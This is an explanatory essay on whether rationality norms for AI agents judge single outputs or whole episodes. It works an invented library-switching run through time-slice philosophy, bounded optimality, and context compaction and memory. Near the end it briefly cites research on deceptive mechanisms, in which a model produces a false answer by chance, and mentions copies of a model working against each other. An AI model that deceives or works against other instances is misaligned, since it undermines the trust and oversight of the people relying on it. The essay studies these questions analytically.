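# Whether rationality norms for AI agents apply to each output or to whole episodes

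## Outputs, episodes and norms of rationality

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over many rounds, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have norms for when a thinker or decision-maker counts as rational. Anyone applying those norms to an agent has to decide whether to apply them to each output or to the whole run, also called an episode. The choice matters because every output can look reasonable even when the run as a whole does not, and a sensible run can include outputs that look foolish on their own.

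In the following invented record, each of an agent's choices is reasonable, but the run as a whole is wasteful. A user asks the agent for a program that turns sales data into reports, and wants the reports to appear quickly and look good. Two software libraries, Alder and Birch, could do the job. Alder is fast but produces plain pages, while Birch is slow but produces attractive ones.

| Steps | What the agent does | Reason it gives |
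|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reads the documentation of both libraries | |
| 3 | Chooses Alder | The program will run nightly over thousands of files, so speed comes first |
| 4–8 | Writes the report module with Alder | |
| 9 | Deletes the module and changes to Birch | People will read these reports, so looks come first |
| 10–14 | Writes the module with Birch | |
| 15 | Deletes the module and changes to Alder | Speed comes first |
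| 16–20 | Writes the module with Alder | |
| 21 | Deletes the module and changes to Birch | Looks come first |
| 22–26 | Writes the module with Birch | |
| 27 | Tells the user that the program is ready | |

Nothing the agent reads after step 2 is relevant to the choice of library. The user never said whether speed or looks mattered more, so the request can fairly be read as favoring either. Yet the agent spends 15 of its 27 steps on code that it then deletes.

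### Two standards for one record

On the momentary standard, an assessor judges each output only by the information, beliefs and goals the agent had when it produced that output. The usual measure of a choice, given these, is expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the assessor multiplies its value in each possible case by the agent's credence in that case (its degree of belief, expressed as a probability) and adds the results. If the agent has a credence of 0.8 that Birch will install on the user's server, and Birch is worth 10 if it installs and nothing if it does not, Birch's expected utility is 8.

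Suppose that, in the library run, Alder has an expected score of 10 for speed and 4 for looks, and Birch has 4 for speed and 10 for looks. Let *w* be the weight that speed deserves, and 1 − *w* the weight for looks. A program built on Alder is then worth 4 + 6*w*, and one built on Birch is worth 10 − 6*w*. Suppose also that the request leaves open any *w* between 0.3 and 0.7, and that each rewrite takes 1 point off the score. At step 9 the agent puts *w* at 0.3, so changing to Birch is better, because it gives 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 and staying with Alder gives 5.8. At step 15 the agent puts *w* at 0.7, and the same calculation favours changing back to Alder, so every choice in the record passes.

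Under the episode standard, which has two versions, the assessor judges the run as a whole. The pattern version concerns how the agent's states and acts fit together over the run. The library run fails this version because the agent reversed its priorities three times with nothing to prompt it and ended up worse off than if it had never switched. After three rewrites, the finished program is worth 7 − 6*w*. Using Birch throughout would have been worth 3 points more. Using Alder throughout would also have been worth more for any *w* above 0.25, which covers every weighting the request allows.

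The policy version concerns the rule that produced the run. A policy assigns an act, or probabilities of acts, to every situation the agent can distinguish. For example, a policy might include the rule "keep the present library unless a test fails". Suppose the agent's policy was to reconsider which library to use at steps 3, 9, 15 and 21, and that it was equally likely to favour speed or looks each time. Before the run begins, the expected number of switches under that policy is 1.5 and the run is equally likely to end with either library, so the policy's expected value is 7 − 1.5, or 5.5. A policy of choosing a library by coin toss and keeping it has an expected value of 7.

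This run fails on both versions, but the two can disagree about other runs. In one run out of eight, the agent with the unstable policy will favour the same library at all four weighings. Its record then passes the pattern version, although the policy behind it is the same poor one. Switching three times is not a fault in itself, since the run could pass on either version if a failed test had prompted each change.

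Existing definitions in computer science do not settle which standard to use. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no single definition of a rational agent, and the definitions they collected support different standards. Perfect rationality, which they take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, means maximising expected utility with every action, so it tests one act at a time. An agent has bounded optimality if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any other agent with the same computing resources. This definition compares whole agents, which makes it much closer to the policy version. The survey also separates judging the results of reasoning from judging the reasoning itself. That is a further question, since an assessor can examine the reasoning in one output or across an episode.

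### What an agent carries from step to step

Whether the agent's step 15 was rational depends on the information it had at that point, which may leave out much of what had happened by then.

A language-model agent runs in a loop. The model reads its context (instructions, the task and some history), which is all the text available to it for that output. It then produces the output, often with some reasoning first. The output may be a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to, say, open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. An output together with its result is a step, and the steps from the start of a task to its end make up an episode. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers using its GPT models, describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. The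 continuity of a run therefore comes from earlier text, which either the developer's program resends or OpenAI's servers store and chain to the next request.

That text may or may not include the agent's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, treats a whole chain of tool calls and results as one turn, which ends when the model completes its response to the user. Within a turn, developers must send the model's reasoning back complete and unaltered. All 27 steps of the library run would fall in one turn, so by default the agent at step 15 would still have its reasoning from steps 3 and 9. Once the user writes again, whether the reasoning is kept depends on the model. As of October 2026, Claude Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6 and the newest Claude families keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older models lose it.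 Changing models mid-task can also remove it. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the reasoning from earlier turns, but switching the other way on Anthropic's own service preserves it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older guide, shows a conversation in which the system discards reasoning after each step, whereas the current OpenAI guide describes a setting, on models that support it, that puts the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the context.

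Long runs outgrow the context's maximum length, and developers then shorten the context, which they can do by deleting parts of it by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional setting that takes effect at 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder, keeping only the three most recent by default. In a longer version of the library run, the documentation from steps 1 and 2 would be among the first results replaced.

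Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary. In Anthropic's worked example, a history of more than fifty exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand tokens. The default instructions ask for decisions and their rationale, and for approaches that failed and why, so a good summary would record that the agent had already tried Alder and given it up. The default summary may still drop something that a later turn needs, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own instructions when that happens. It also offers ways to keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic says that compaction is poorly suited to tasks that require precise recall of early details. Compaction can also occur inside a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a page on its testing framework Inspect, describes automatic compaction when the context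 is 90 per cent full, with a warning beforehand so that a model with a memory tool can save what it needs.

Less carries over between sessions, meaning stretches of work with one continuous context. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry over: instruction files that users write and notes that the model writes for itself. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature, which is off by default, and OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instruction file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets a model create and edit files that outlast a session. The tool comes with a standing instruction to assume that the context may be lost at any moment, along with any progress not saved to a file. For software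 projects, Anthropic recommends a progress log, partly so that the model doesn't have to retrace earlier decisions in a new session.

These details can reverse the verdict on step 15 even under the momentary standard. If the agent can still read what it did at steps 3 and 9, it has evidence about its own behavior and should expect to weigh the libraries afresh at step 21, a decision that could go either way. With *w* at 0.7, changing to Alder now is equally likely to end at 7.2 or, after one more switch back, at 3.8, for an average of 5.5. Staying with Birch is equally likely to end at 5.8 or 7.2, for an average of 6.5, so the agent should stay with Birch. But if compaction has left it with only the list of each library's merits and a note that the module uses Birch, it has no reason to predict another reversal, and changing to Alder meets the standard as before.

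An assessor may not be able to tell which of these situations occurred. When Anthropic's servers clear old material from the context, the developer's program still holds the full history, so the record can include material the agent could no longer read. The record can also lack material the agent had. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, an empty field with the encrypted reasoning beside it. OpenAI's compaction also produces an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret. This is a practical weakness of the momentary standard, which depends on a state the assessor often cannot inspect, whereas anyone can see the three switches and the deleted modules.

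### Whether the norms apply at all

A norm of rationality is a requirement on what a thinker believes, intends or does. A synchronic norm concerns attitudes held at one time. For example, at step 9 the agent should not believe both that Alder is the faster library and that it is not. A diachronic norm concerns how attitudes at different times fit together. If the agent believed at step 3 that Alder was faster, it should not believe at step 9 that Alder is slower unless it has learned something in between. The momentary standard excludes diachronic norms, and the philosopher Brian Hedden's Time-Slice Rationality is the thesis that there are none.

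Both sorts presuppose that the system has attitudes to judge. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out what that would take and distinguishes two senses of "rational". In the thin sense, which the paper calls deflationary, an AI is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the representational sense, it is rational if its behaviour arises in the proper way from internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world. The policy version of the episode standard can largely make do with the thin sense, because it ranks rules of behaviour by their results. The momentary standard needs the representational sense, because judging that step 9 was reasonable given what the agent believed assumes that the agent has beliefs.

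Hofweber and colleagues also separate the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of norms that apply to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it. An assessor who finds three pointless switches in a log could therefore attribute them either to bad reasoning or to a mechanism that can't properly be described in terms of reasons. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this situation to social scientists encountering strange behaviour in another culture, and recommend the social sciences' pragmatic, pluralist methods for deciding when "irrational" is the right word.

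Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on its training. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how text continues, and without further training its internal states are correct insofar as they help it predict. Even an accurate representation of the world would only be a means to prediction, and so would not be a belief. The training text also contradicts itself, so requiring consistency would conflict with the task. If human raters then reward the model for truthful answers, its states can acquire truth as an aim, which contradictory states would defeat. Hofweber and colleagues think states could also acquire this aim through something like perception, which would connect the model to the world, or through training on text selected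 for its truth. They concede that raters reward the answers they believe to be true, which are not always true.

To apply norms on degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a measure of credence, which they build from the model's own probabilities for the next word. A model's credence in *p* is the total probability of all the ways it could assent when asked whether *p* is the case, divided by the total probability of all the ways it could assent or dissent. If assent has a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, the model's credence in *p* is 0.75. Credences defined this way can be incoherent, since a model could score 0.6 for both *p* and its negation when the two ought to add up to 1. The measure captures only what a model reveals when asked, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model able to lie.

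Their argument that credences should obey the laws of probability comes from the philosopher James Joyce. A thinker might give a credence of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation. If inaccuracy is the squared distance of each credence from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the total is 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52, whichever claim is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.50 either way, so a thinker who aims at truth has a better option whatever the facts are. The argument depends only on the aim of truth, so it covers a truth-tuned model as well as a person.

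All of this concerns beliefs at a single time, where Hofweber and colleagues deliberately start. They argue that reasoning extends over time, that it is hard to say whether a model reasons well before settling whether any norm applies to it, and that contradiction at one moment is the simplest case. Starting there does not support the claim that only synchronic norms exist. They also doubt that Bayesian updating, the standard diachronic norm for revising credences in light of evidence, applies to most present models, because nobody has explained what evidence is for a language model. The belief changes they consider are made from outside by engineers, who retrain or edit the model, and are not the model's responses to reasons.

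That reason looks weaker for agents than for a 2024 model on its own. An agent that runs a speed test on Alder gets a result that depends on how fast Alder is, and its next output can respond to that result. If tool results count as evidence, a norm of updating has something to govern. Hofweber and colleagues leave this open, saying that diachronic norms might apply to future models once the notion of evidence is clear.

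Their remaining claim about change carries over to agents more directly. They hold that synchronic norms apply to a model's present state, however it arose. Suppose that compaction turns "the user cares most about speed" into "the user cares most about looks". The new context is coherent, and an agent that now changes from Alder to Birch violates no synchronic norm. Its choice is rational by the momentary standard, and the fault lies in the summary. But the episode standard covers the whole run, including the summary, so by that standard the agent's run has gone wrong.

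## Choosing a standard: the moment or the process

Whether to excuse an agent misled by a faulty summary depends on whether rationality concerns the agent's state at a moment or something that extends over time. Philosophers have debated this mostly with people in mind. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues for the first view, beginning with two stories about physicists.

Fickle Frank keeps changing his mind during the day about how to interpret quantum mechanics, though he gets no new evidence. At breakfast he is fairly sure that the Everett interpretation, which involves many universes, is correct. By mid-morning he favours the Copenhagen interpretation, at lunchtime he favours the de Broglie–Bohm theory, and by afternoon tea he is convinced that some hidden-variable approach must be right. In the other story, set at a conference in Frankfurt, a team from MIT favours Everett, a Cambridge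 professor favours Copenhagen, and the audience as a whole holds at least a dozen competing views.

Frank seems irrational and the physicists don't. Hedden thinks the difference lies in their evidence. Frank has the same evidence all day, and that alone requires him to hold the same beliefs all day. The physicists can rationally disagree because, on a natural reading of the story, they have different evidence. Two physicists who shared all their evidence would have to agree. Hedden rejects the explanation that people must keep their beliefs in line with their own past beliefs but not with other people's. That explanation would make the library run, with its three unprompted reversals, irrational for the same reason as Frank's day.

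### Synchronicity and Impartiality

A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. The first of Hedden's two claims about time-slices, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on the attitudes they have at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, through its effects on the present. The agent's decision at step 3 can bear on what it should do at step 9 only if its context still records the decision.

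Impartiality is the claim that a person's beliefs about their own past or future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes. Suppose an agent finds a note in its progress log that Alder is the faster library. Under Impartiality, the agent should trust the note exactly as much as it would if an equally well-informed colleague had written it. Hedden (2017) writes that the relationship between an earlier and a later self is not different in kind from the relationship between two distinct agents.

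The original article is about belief, mainly what someone ought to believe given their evidence. Whether they believe it for the right reasons and whether they are a rational person overall are further questions, though Hedden defines both partly in terms of what someone ought to believe. The philosopher Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), defends a version that also covers action. She holds that what is rational for someone at a time depends entirely on their mental states at that time, and that these facts about moments are the only fundamental facts about rationality. On her view, whether someone is a rational person derives from whether their acts and opinions were rational when they occurred. An assessor who followed Moss would judge each output in a 27-step run separately and base any verdict on the run on those results.

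### The argument from perspective

One of Hedden's arguments for Synchronicity starts from the idea that rationality means believing and behaving sensibly given one's perspective. A person's perspective, he says, is their present mental state, so two people in the same mental state ought to believe the same things, whatever their histories. Internalists, who tie rationality to perspective in this way, already hold that someone with unreliable eyesight and no sign of the problem can reason perfectly well from what they seem to see. Hedden argues that they should treat unreliable memory the same way. An agent reading a false summary is in much the same position as a person with a false memory.

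Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts this argument but denies that it rules out diachronic norms. He compares it to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno reasoned that since an arrow in flight does not move at any single instant, it never moves. This does not follow, because an arrow moves over an interval. Likewise, even if a person's mental state at each instant settles what they should believe at that instant, some requirements may apply only to intervals. A police officer's order not to move is one example, since nobody can disobey it at an instant.

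A norm on intervals still ties rationality to perspective, because a person's perspective over an interval consists of their mental states during it. In the compaction case, from step 3 to step 9, the agent first believes that the user cares most about speed and later believes that the user cares most about looks. A norm on intervals could count that unprompted change against the run using only the agent's perspective over those steps.

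Hedden does intend to exclude such norms. Lenman (2017) reports in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden's 2015 book restates Synchronicity as the thesis that all requirements of rationality are synchronic. But the argument from perspective still only settles what someone ought to think at each time, so it doesn't establish that thesis. Moss's claim that facts about moments are the only fundamental ones needs separate support for the same reason.

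### The argument from duplication

Hedden's other argument, which also supports Impartiality, uses puzzle cases about personal identity. A woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her, then vaporises her body and at the same moment creates two duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Both match Pre molecule for molecule and share all her mental states. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has survived as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither.

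Now suppose that Lefty learns something new as soon as she appears. Hedden argues that what she should believe depends on her evidence, not on whether she is Pre. Under conditionalization, the usual form of Bayesian updating, it does depend on whether she is Pre. If she is, her new credences are tied to Pre's old ones, but if she isn't, she has in effect just come into existence and can start from any reasonable credences. Lefty may well have inherited Pre's credences, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to be bound by them.

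The case supports Impartiality because Pre can also take an interest in her duplicates' opinions. If someone tells her in advance what Lefty and Righty will each believe about quantum mechanics, she can decide how much weight to give those beliefs without deciding which of the two she will become. The weight depends on how well informed they will be and how well they will reason, just as it would for a weather forecaster.

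A defender of diachronic norms might replace identity with psychological continuity, which Lefty and Righty both have with Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a rule could make past credences constrain someone more or less strongly. He also asks why continuity should matter at all, given that what someone ought to believe depends on evidence about what is true.

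Podgorski answers both objections by changing what the norms apply to. Conditionalization only compares credences before and after, so a person could satisfy it if lightning strikes happened to rearrange their credences in the right way. Podgorski instead proposes norms on processes such as reasoning, where a process is a continuous pattern of causally connected mental states. He understands psychological continuity as a matter of how mental states cause one another, so a weaker connection is a different causal pattern, which the norms can assess. Because the norms are on causal patterns, it is also clear why they apply only where there are causal connections.

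Hedden could still say that norms on processes add nothing once we know each time-slice's evidence. Podgorski offers two cases against this. In one, his friend Minnie promises to come to his party. She is a compulsive liar, so her promise is normally a sign that she won't come, but she is also superstitious and always keeps promises made on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and he knows all this. But forming a belief takes a little time, and he will forget the date at the very moment he finishes forming it. His evidence at that moment will support the belief that Minnie won't come, but to arrive at that belief he would have to ignore excellent evidence while he was still thinking. Podgorski concludes that the rational belief to form is that she will come.

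In the other case, a woman acquires some evidence and reasons from it to a new belief. A second woman acquires the same evidence and begins the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her halfway through, and she forgets the evidence and stops. Lightning also strikes a third woman and happens to put her brain into the state of someone who has that evidence and is halfway through that reasoning, and she goes on to form the belief. If we join the first half of the second woman's history to the second half of the third's, we get the same sequence of momentary states as the first woman's, but only the first woman formed a belief in response to evidence.

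The lightning case is harder for Hedden to answer. He holds that losing evidence is unfortunate but not irrational, so he could say that the belief about Minnie is unsupported when it arrives, though nobody could have done better. In the lightning case, he can't point to any such difference between moments. He would have to deny that being rational depends partly on responding to evidence, as distinct from being in the right states in the right order.

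### What Fickle Frank requires

Hedden also has to explain what is wrong with Frank. Many epistemologists think that one body of evidence can permit several states of belief. They can then say that Frank violates a diachronic norm against switching between permitted states, but Hedden can't. He instead adopts Uniqueness, the thesis that a total body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Frank's evidence stays the same while his state of belief changes, so he can be rational at most at one of the four times.

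Hedden defends Uniqueness by arguing that evidence cannot support the same claim to two different degrees at once, and that anyone who thought it could would have to regard their own beliefs as an accident of where they started. He answers the objection that sensible people disagree, as jurors do in a hard case, by saying that jurors who have heard the same testimony still bring different memories and background knowledge, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the ordinary sense. He accepts that standards such as simplicity and explanatory power may conflict, with no correct way to weigh them. He thinks the only rational state in that case is an imprecise one that spans all the permitted weightings.

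Whether the library run passes the momentary standard depends partly on whether the evidence supports a single weight or a range. Suppose the agent's evidence about what the user wants supports exactly one weight for speed, 0.5. Both libraries are then worth the same, so a rewrite is never worth the effort. Each of the three switches rests on a weight the evidence did not support, so the run fails even by the momentary standard. If the rational state instead spans every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, changing from Alder to Birch at step 9 leaves the program 1.4 points better at one end of the range and 3.4 points worse at the other. Some decision rules for imprecise states allow any act that is best on at least one weighting, and under those rules every switch passes again.

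Uniqueness about belief does not apply to the weights if they express the agent's own preferences rather than a belief about the user. In the article, Hedden doubts that rationality dictates preferences, at least between flavours of ice cream. According to Lenman, Hedden goes further in the book and defends a uniquely rational set of preferences over complete ways the world might be, arguing that basic moral truths can be known by reflection alone, so an ideally rational agent would be certain of them. Lenman finds this argument far too quick, and points out that nobody has preferences between possibilities described in such detail.

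Podgorski instead objects that Uniqueness keeps a person's beliefs steady only if their evidence is steady, and he doubts that any available account of evidence can guarantee this. If beliefs count as evidence, Frank's evidence changes whenever his beliefs do. If only knowledge counts, his wavering may destroy knowledge. If only present experience counts, there is too little of it to support most of what anyone believes. A software agent's context seems more promising, because its text stays the same unless something edits or adds to it. But the context usually includes the agent's own reasoning, so an agent that writes at step 9 that looks come first may have that sentence in its evidence by step 10.

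Hedden mentions an alternative that doesn't rely on Uniqueness. At each moment, a person ought not to be disposed to abandon their current credences for others. This is a synchronic norm, because a disposition is something a person has at a time. If we extend the norm from credences to priorities, the agent with the unstable policy breaks it throughout the run, even if the agent happens never to switch. Hedden concedes that a disposition may fail to show itself, so someone disposed to keep their views might still change them wildly without breaking the norm.

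### Why inconsistency looks irrational

If there are no diachronic norms, something has to explain why there seem to be. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes one strategy sceptics use, which is to appeal to synchronic rules that mimic diachronic norms when people follow them over time. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers a psychological explanation without taking a side on whether such norms exist.

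Someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, and then another nickel to trade back, has suffered what Doody calls diachronic misfortune. They have ended up worse off, by their own standards, than if they had chosen some other sequence of acts available to them. Such misfortune is not always irrational, since everyone who loses a bet suffers it, so we need to explain why only some cases look foolish.

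Doody compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then chooses a box to keep. She slightly prefers the beach and puts the voucher in B, which is reasonable if she thinks her preference is at least as likely to last as not. Then she comes to prefer skiing and takes A, without the voucher. In the second show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise. A die roll decided which box holds which, and she knows there was a five in six chance that the ranch holiday went in B. She puts the voucher in B, learns that the ranch holiday is in A, and takes A. Both contestants would have done better to put the voucher in A, but only the first seems irrational.

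According to Doody, the difference is that the first contestant could have hidden her misfortune. If she had taken B and the voucher, her behaviour would have fitted a story in which she knew her own mind and everything went to plan. In the second show, the contestant could not have disguised the lost bet. People want to come across as good teammates, so they have a standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. Someone who passes up an easy chance to protect such a story fails to serve one of her present aims. This failure is synchronic, though it looks like inconsistency over time.

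A software agent need not have any such desire. Doody says we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about asocial creatures or imaginary agents who care only about money. If he is right, the sense that the library run is irrational may come partly from a habit formed in judging people. The user still loses something because of the rewrites, and an assessor can report that loss without calling the agent irrational.

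### Right answers and how agents reach them

Lenman objects that the time-slice view leaves out reasoning. He reports that the book treats stable intentions as useful in the way a good memory is, and reasoning as something that limited creatures need but ideal ones could do without. Lenman calls this outsourcing and asks what is left. He imagines Professor Instinct, who never reflects but whose instincts always lead him to the right belief and decision. He also imagines Professor Lucky, who picks her beliefs and decisions at random and, against enormous odds, is right every time. If rationality means having the right attitudes at each moment, Professor Lucky is perfectly rational, which Lenman takes to be absurd.

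Hedden has a partial answer. He agrees that someone who woke from a blow to the head with the right credences would not hold them for the right reasons, and he proposes explaining this by the person's present dispositions, such as what they would believe given other evidence. Professor Lucky lacks the right dispositions at every moment of her life. But this answer makes the momentary standard depend on how an agent would behave in situations that never arise, which brings it close to the policy version of the episode standard.

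Lenman concedes that judging moments makes some sense for belief, which aims at truth, but he thinks it makes much less sense for action. For Aristotle, the aim of practical reason is a flourishing life, which is not something a person has at an instant. Someone who hopes for a peace deal wants the people in charge to prefer peace because that will help to end the war. Similarly, the user in the library run wants a program that works, and the agent's priorities at step 9 matter for what they contribute to it.

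In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum develops a theory of practical rationality that applies primarily to actions that take time, such as writing a book, rather than to choices or preferences at a moment. A writer can take a coffee break at almost any moment without harming the book. If she takes one at every such moment, she will never write it, but no particular break need have been the mistake. Her rationality at each moment therefore doesn't determine whether she was rational over the year. An AI agent that can always usefully read one more page of documentation before starting work is in the same position.

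Hedden, by contrast, holds that the rational "ought" applies primarily to decisions at particular moments, because nobody can carry out a sequence of acts without the cooperation of their later selves. This fits a language model well, since it can produce only the present output. A defender of the momentary standard could add that, if every value and probability were exact, some break from work would be the first to do more harm than good. Tenenbaum answers that an end such as writing a good book in a reasonable time is too indefinite to single out that break. This answer helps him little when an agent has an explicit score and a deadline, but much more when a user asks for something attractive, fairly soon.

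### Judging the program

The policy version of the episode standard has roots in the study of machines with limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian begin *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by arguing that perfect rationality is unattainable in practice, because it takes time to work out which act has the highest expected utility. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move only after its time had run out.

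They therefore compare programs instead of acts. Let *M* be a machine, *l* a program that it can run, and **E** the set of environments the agent might face, where each environment *E* has a probability *p*(*E*). Running the program in an environment produces a history, and the designer's utility function gives that history a value *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*). The value of the program is the average over all the environments:

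*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value.

The program that scores best on average can still give a worse answer than another program on a particular occasion. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the agent gives the best answer it has by then. If it runs the procedures from fastest to slowest, it scores 0.2 when the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 when it falls later. This averages 0.25, and no other order does better. But if the deadline falls at 8 seconds, an agent that ran the slowest procedure first would score 0.7 instead of 0.5, even though it averages only 0.21.

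Russell and Subramanian assess programs partly for a practical reason: acts come from programs, and "it is over programs that designers have control". They compare the change to one in moral philosophy, from judging individual acts to judging general policies for acting. Their utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent need not represent it or even reason. Professor Instinct could do very well by this standard. Professor Lucky would do badly, because her random procedure does terribly on average, however well it turned out for her.

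The economist Robert Aumann uses a similar distinction to explain human behaviour. *Rule Rationality* (Aumann, 2017) defines act-rationality as choosing the best act in each situation, and rule-rationality as choosing, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best on the whole but not necessarily every time. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which two strangers who will never interact again have $100 to divide. One makes an offer, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders usually reject an offer of $20, although accepting it would leave them better off. Aumann attributes this to a good general rule against letting people mistreat you, which works through feelings such as pride and insult. Such rules come from evolution, which responds to common situations. In the journal version, *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019), he says that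 they may work poorly in exceptional or contrived ones.

An assessor who relies on rules has to decide how detailed the rules may be. "Reject insulting offers, except from strangers you will never meet again" would have earned the responders more. With enough such exceptions, the best rule would pick the best act every time, and rule-rationality would no longer differ from act-rationality in cases like this one. Russell and Subramanian limit this detail by comparing only programs that a given machine can run in the time available. The verdict still depends on which environments the designer expects and how likely each one is. Finding the best program is also very hard in practice, and they say they are not yet ready to name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.

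### Copied runs and policies chosen in advance

Hedden and Podgorski wrote about people. The application to software that follows is an extension of their arguments, not something either of them claims.

Developers routinely duplicate software agents. A developer can copy an agent's context after step 8 of the library run and let two runs continue from it. Both start with the same instructions, module and reasons for choosing Alder. Model outputs are usually partly random, so one run may keep Alder while the other deletes the module and changes to Birch. Asking which run is the original agent seems pointless, and nobody needs the answer to say what either should do next. This supports Hedden against any norm that binds an agent only to its own earlier choices. To judge whether changing to Birch violated such a norm, an assessor would first have to decide whether the run that changed was the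 agent that made the choice at step 3.

Copying is a much smaller problem for Podgorski's view. The text of the agent's reasoning at step 3 is in both contexts, so it helps cause what both runs do at step 9. Norms on processes can therefore apply to each run, from the shared beginning to its own end, whichever is the original. By those norms, the run that changed to Birch for no reason reasoned badly. Hedden also has to find fault with at least one run, since they drew different conclusions from the same evidence and Uniqueness allows at most one of them to be right.

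Developers of software agents are also in the position that Russell and Subramanian describe. They choose the model, the instructions and the rules for shortening the context before the run begins, and are usually not there to make the choice at step 15. They therefore need to know which policy does better on average. In the library case, keeping the first choice does better than repeatedly reconsidering it.

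This is a good reason for developers to use the policy version, but a weak reason to reject Time-Slice Rationality. A developer who picks the better policy does so at a particular time, using the information then available, and the momentary standard applies to that choice as it does to any other. But the developer's choice being rational does not settle whether the agent's outputs are. Suppose the developer tells the agent to keep its library unless a test fails, and the user then mentions at step 4 that only looks matter. The agent has barely started, so changing to Birch would give the user a better program, but the rule requires it to keep Alder. The developer may have chosen the best simple rule available, and the agent's output at step 4 may still be worse for the user than another it could have produced.

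Copying can also give an assessor evidence that a single record lacks. To find out whether the agent's choice of Alder was settled, the assessor can start a hundred runs from the context at the end of step 8. If the agent has the unstable policy, about half of the runs will change to Birch at step 9. If it has a policy of keeping its library, almost none will. The result is relevant to both the policy version and Hedden's proposed norm against being disposed to abandon one's current view, because it shows what the agent was disposed to do at that moment, whether or not it did so in the original run.

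## Deciding what counts as one moment and one agent

To judge whether an agent is rational at a given moment, an assessor has to decide how long the moment lasts and which parts of the system make up the agent. The answers usually seem obvious for people. But a software agent can be divided in several ways, and the choice can change the verdict on a run.

The smallest candidate is the computation behind a single token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes this process in a standard language model. The tokens so far fix the model's internal state, which determines a score for each possible next token. The system then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random according to the scores. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

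| Unit | State it has | What it can respond to | Verdicts that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token computation | The model's internal state, fixed by the text so far | Everything in the context up to that token | Which continuation the model favoured, and how strongly |
| One output | The context, plus what the model has written in this output | The context and its own reasoning as it grows | Whether the reasoning holds up and the act fits it |
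| One step | The same, plus the result of the act | Nothing more, since the result arrives after the output | Whether the act worked |
| One session | A continuous context, unless something shortens it | Tool results, messages and its own earlier decisions | Whether changes of mind had a reason, and whether work was wasted |
| One deployment with its memory store | Instructions and saved files that outlast a session | Notes from earlier sessions | Whether the agent keeps useful records and acts on them |
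| All running copies of a model | The same trained model, but a separate context for each copy | Each copy's own context, plus any messages between copies | How well a policy does on average, and whether copies work against each other |

An episode may take up part of a session or run across several, in which case judging it means including the memory store.

If the unit is as small as one token computation, an assessor can separate the model's probabilities from the result of a random draw. Suppose that at step 9 of the library run the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to staying with Alder and 0.1 to changing to Birch, and the draw selects Birch. The output is a switch, although staying was more probable. Shkolnikov makes the same point about lying, where a model may assign a higher probability to the true answer and still produce a false one by chance. Once "Birch" is in the text, the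 model may write reasons for it, and an assessor who sees only the finished output could mistake those reasons for the cause of the choice.

### An output takes time

Most judgments about reasoning need a larger unit than a token. Suppose the agent writes 400 tokens of reasoning at step 9 before it deletes the module. It starts from the fact that the program will run nightly, then considers who will read the reports, and finally prioritizes appearance. When it writes the last token, its context contains 399 tokens that were not there when it wrote the first. An assessor who judges each output separately is therefore still judging a process rather than a single moment.

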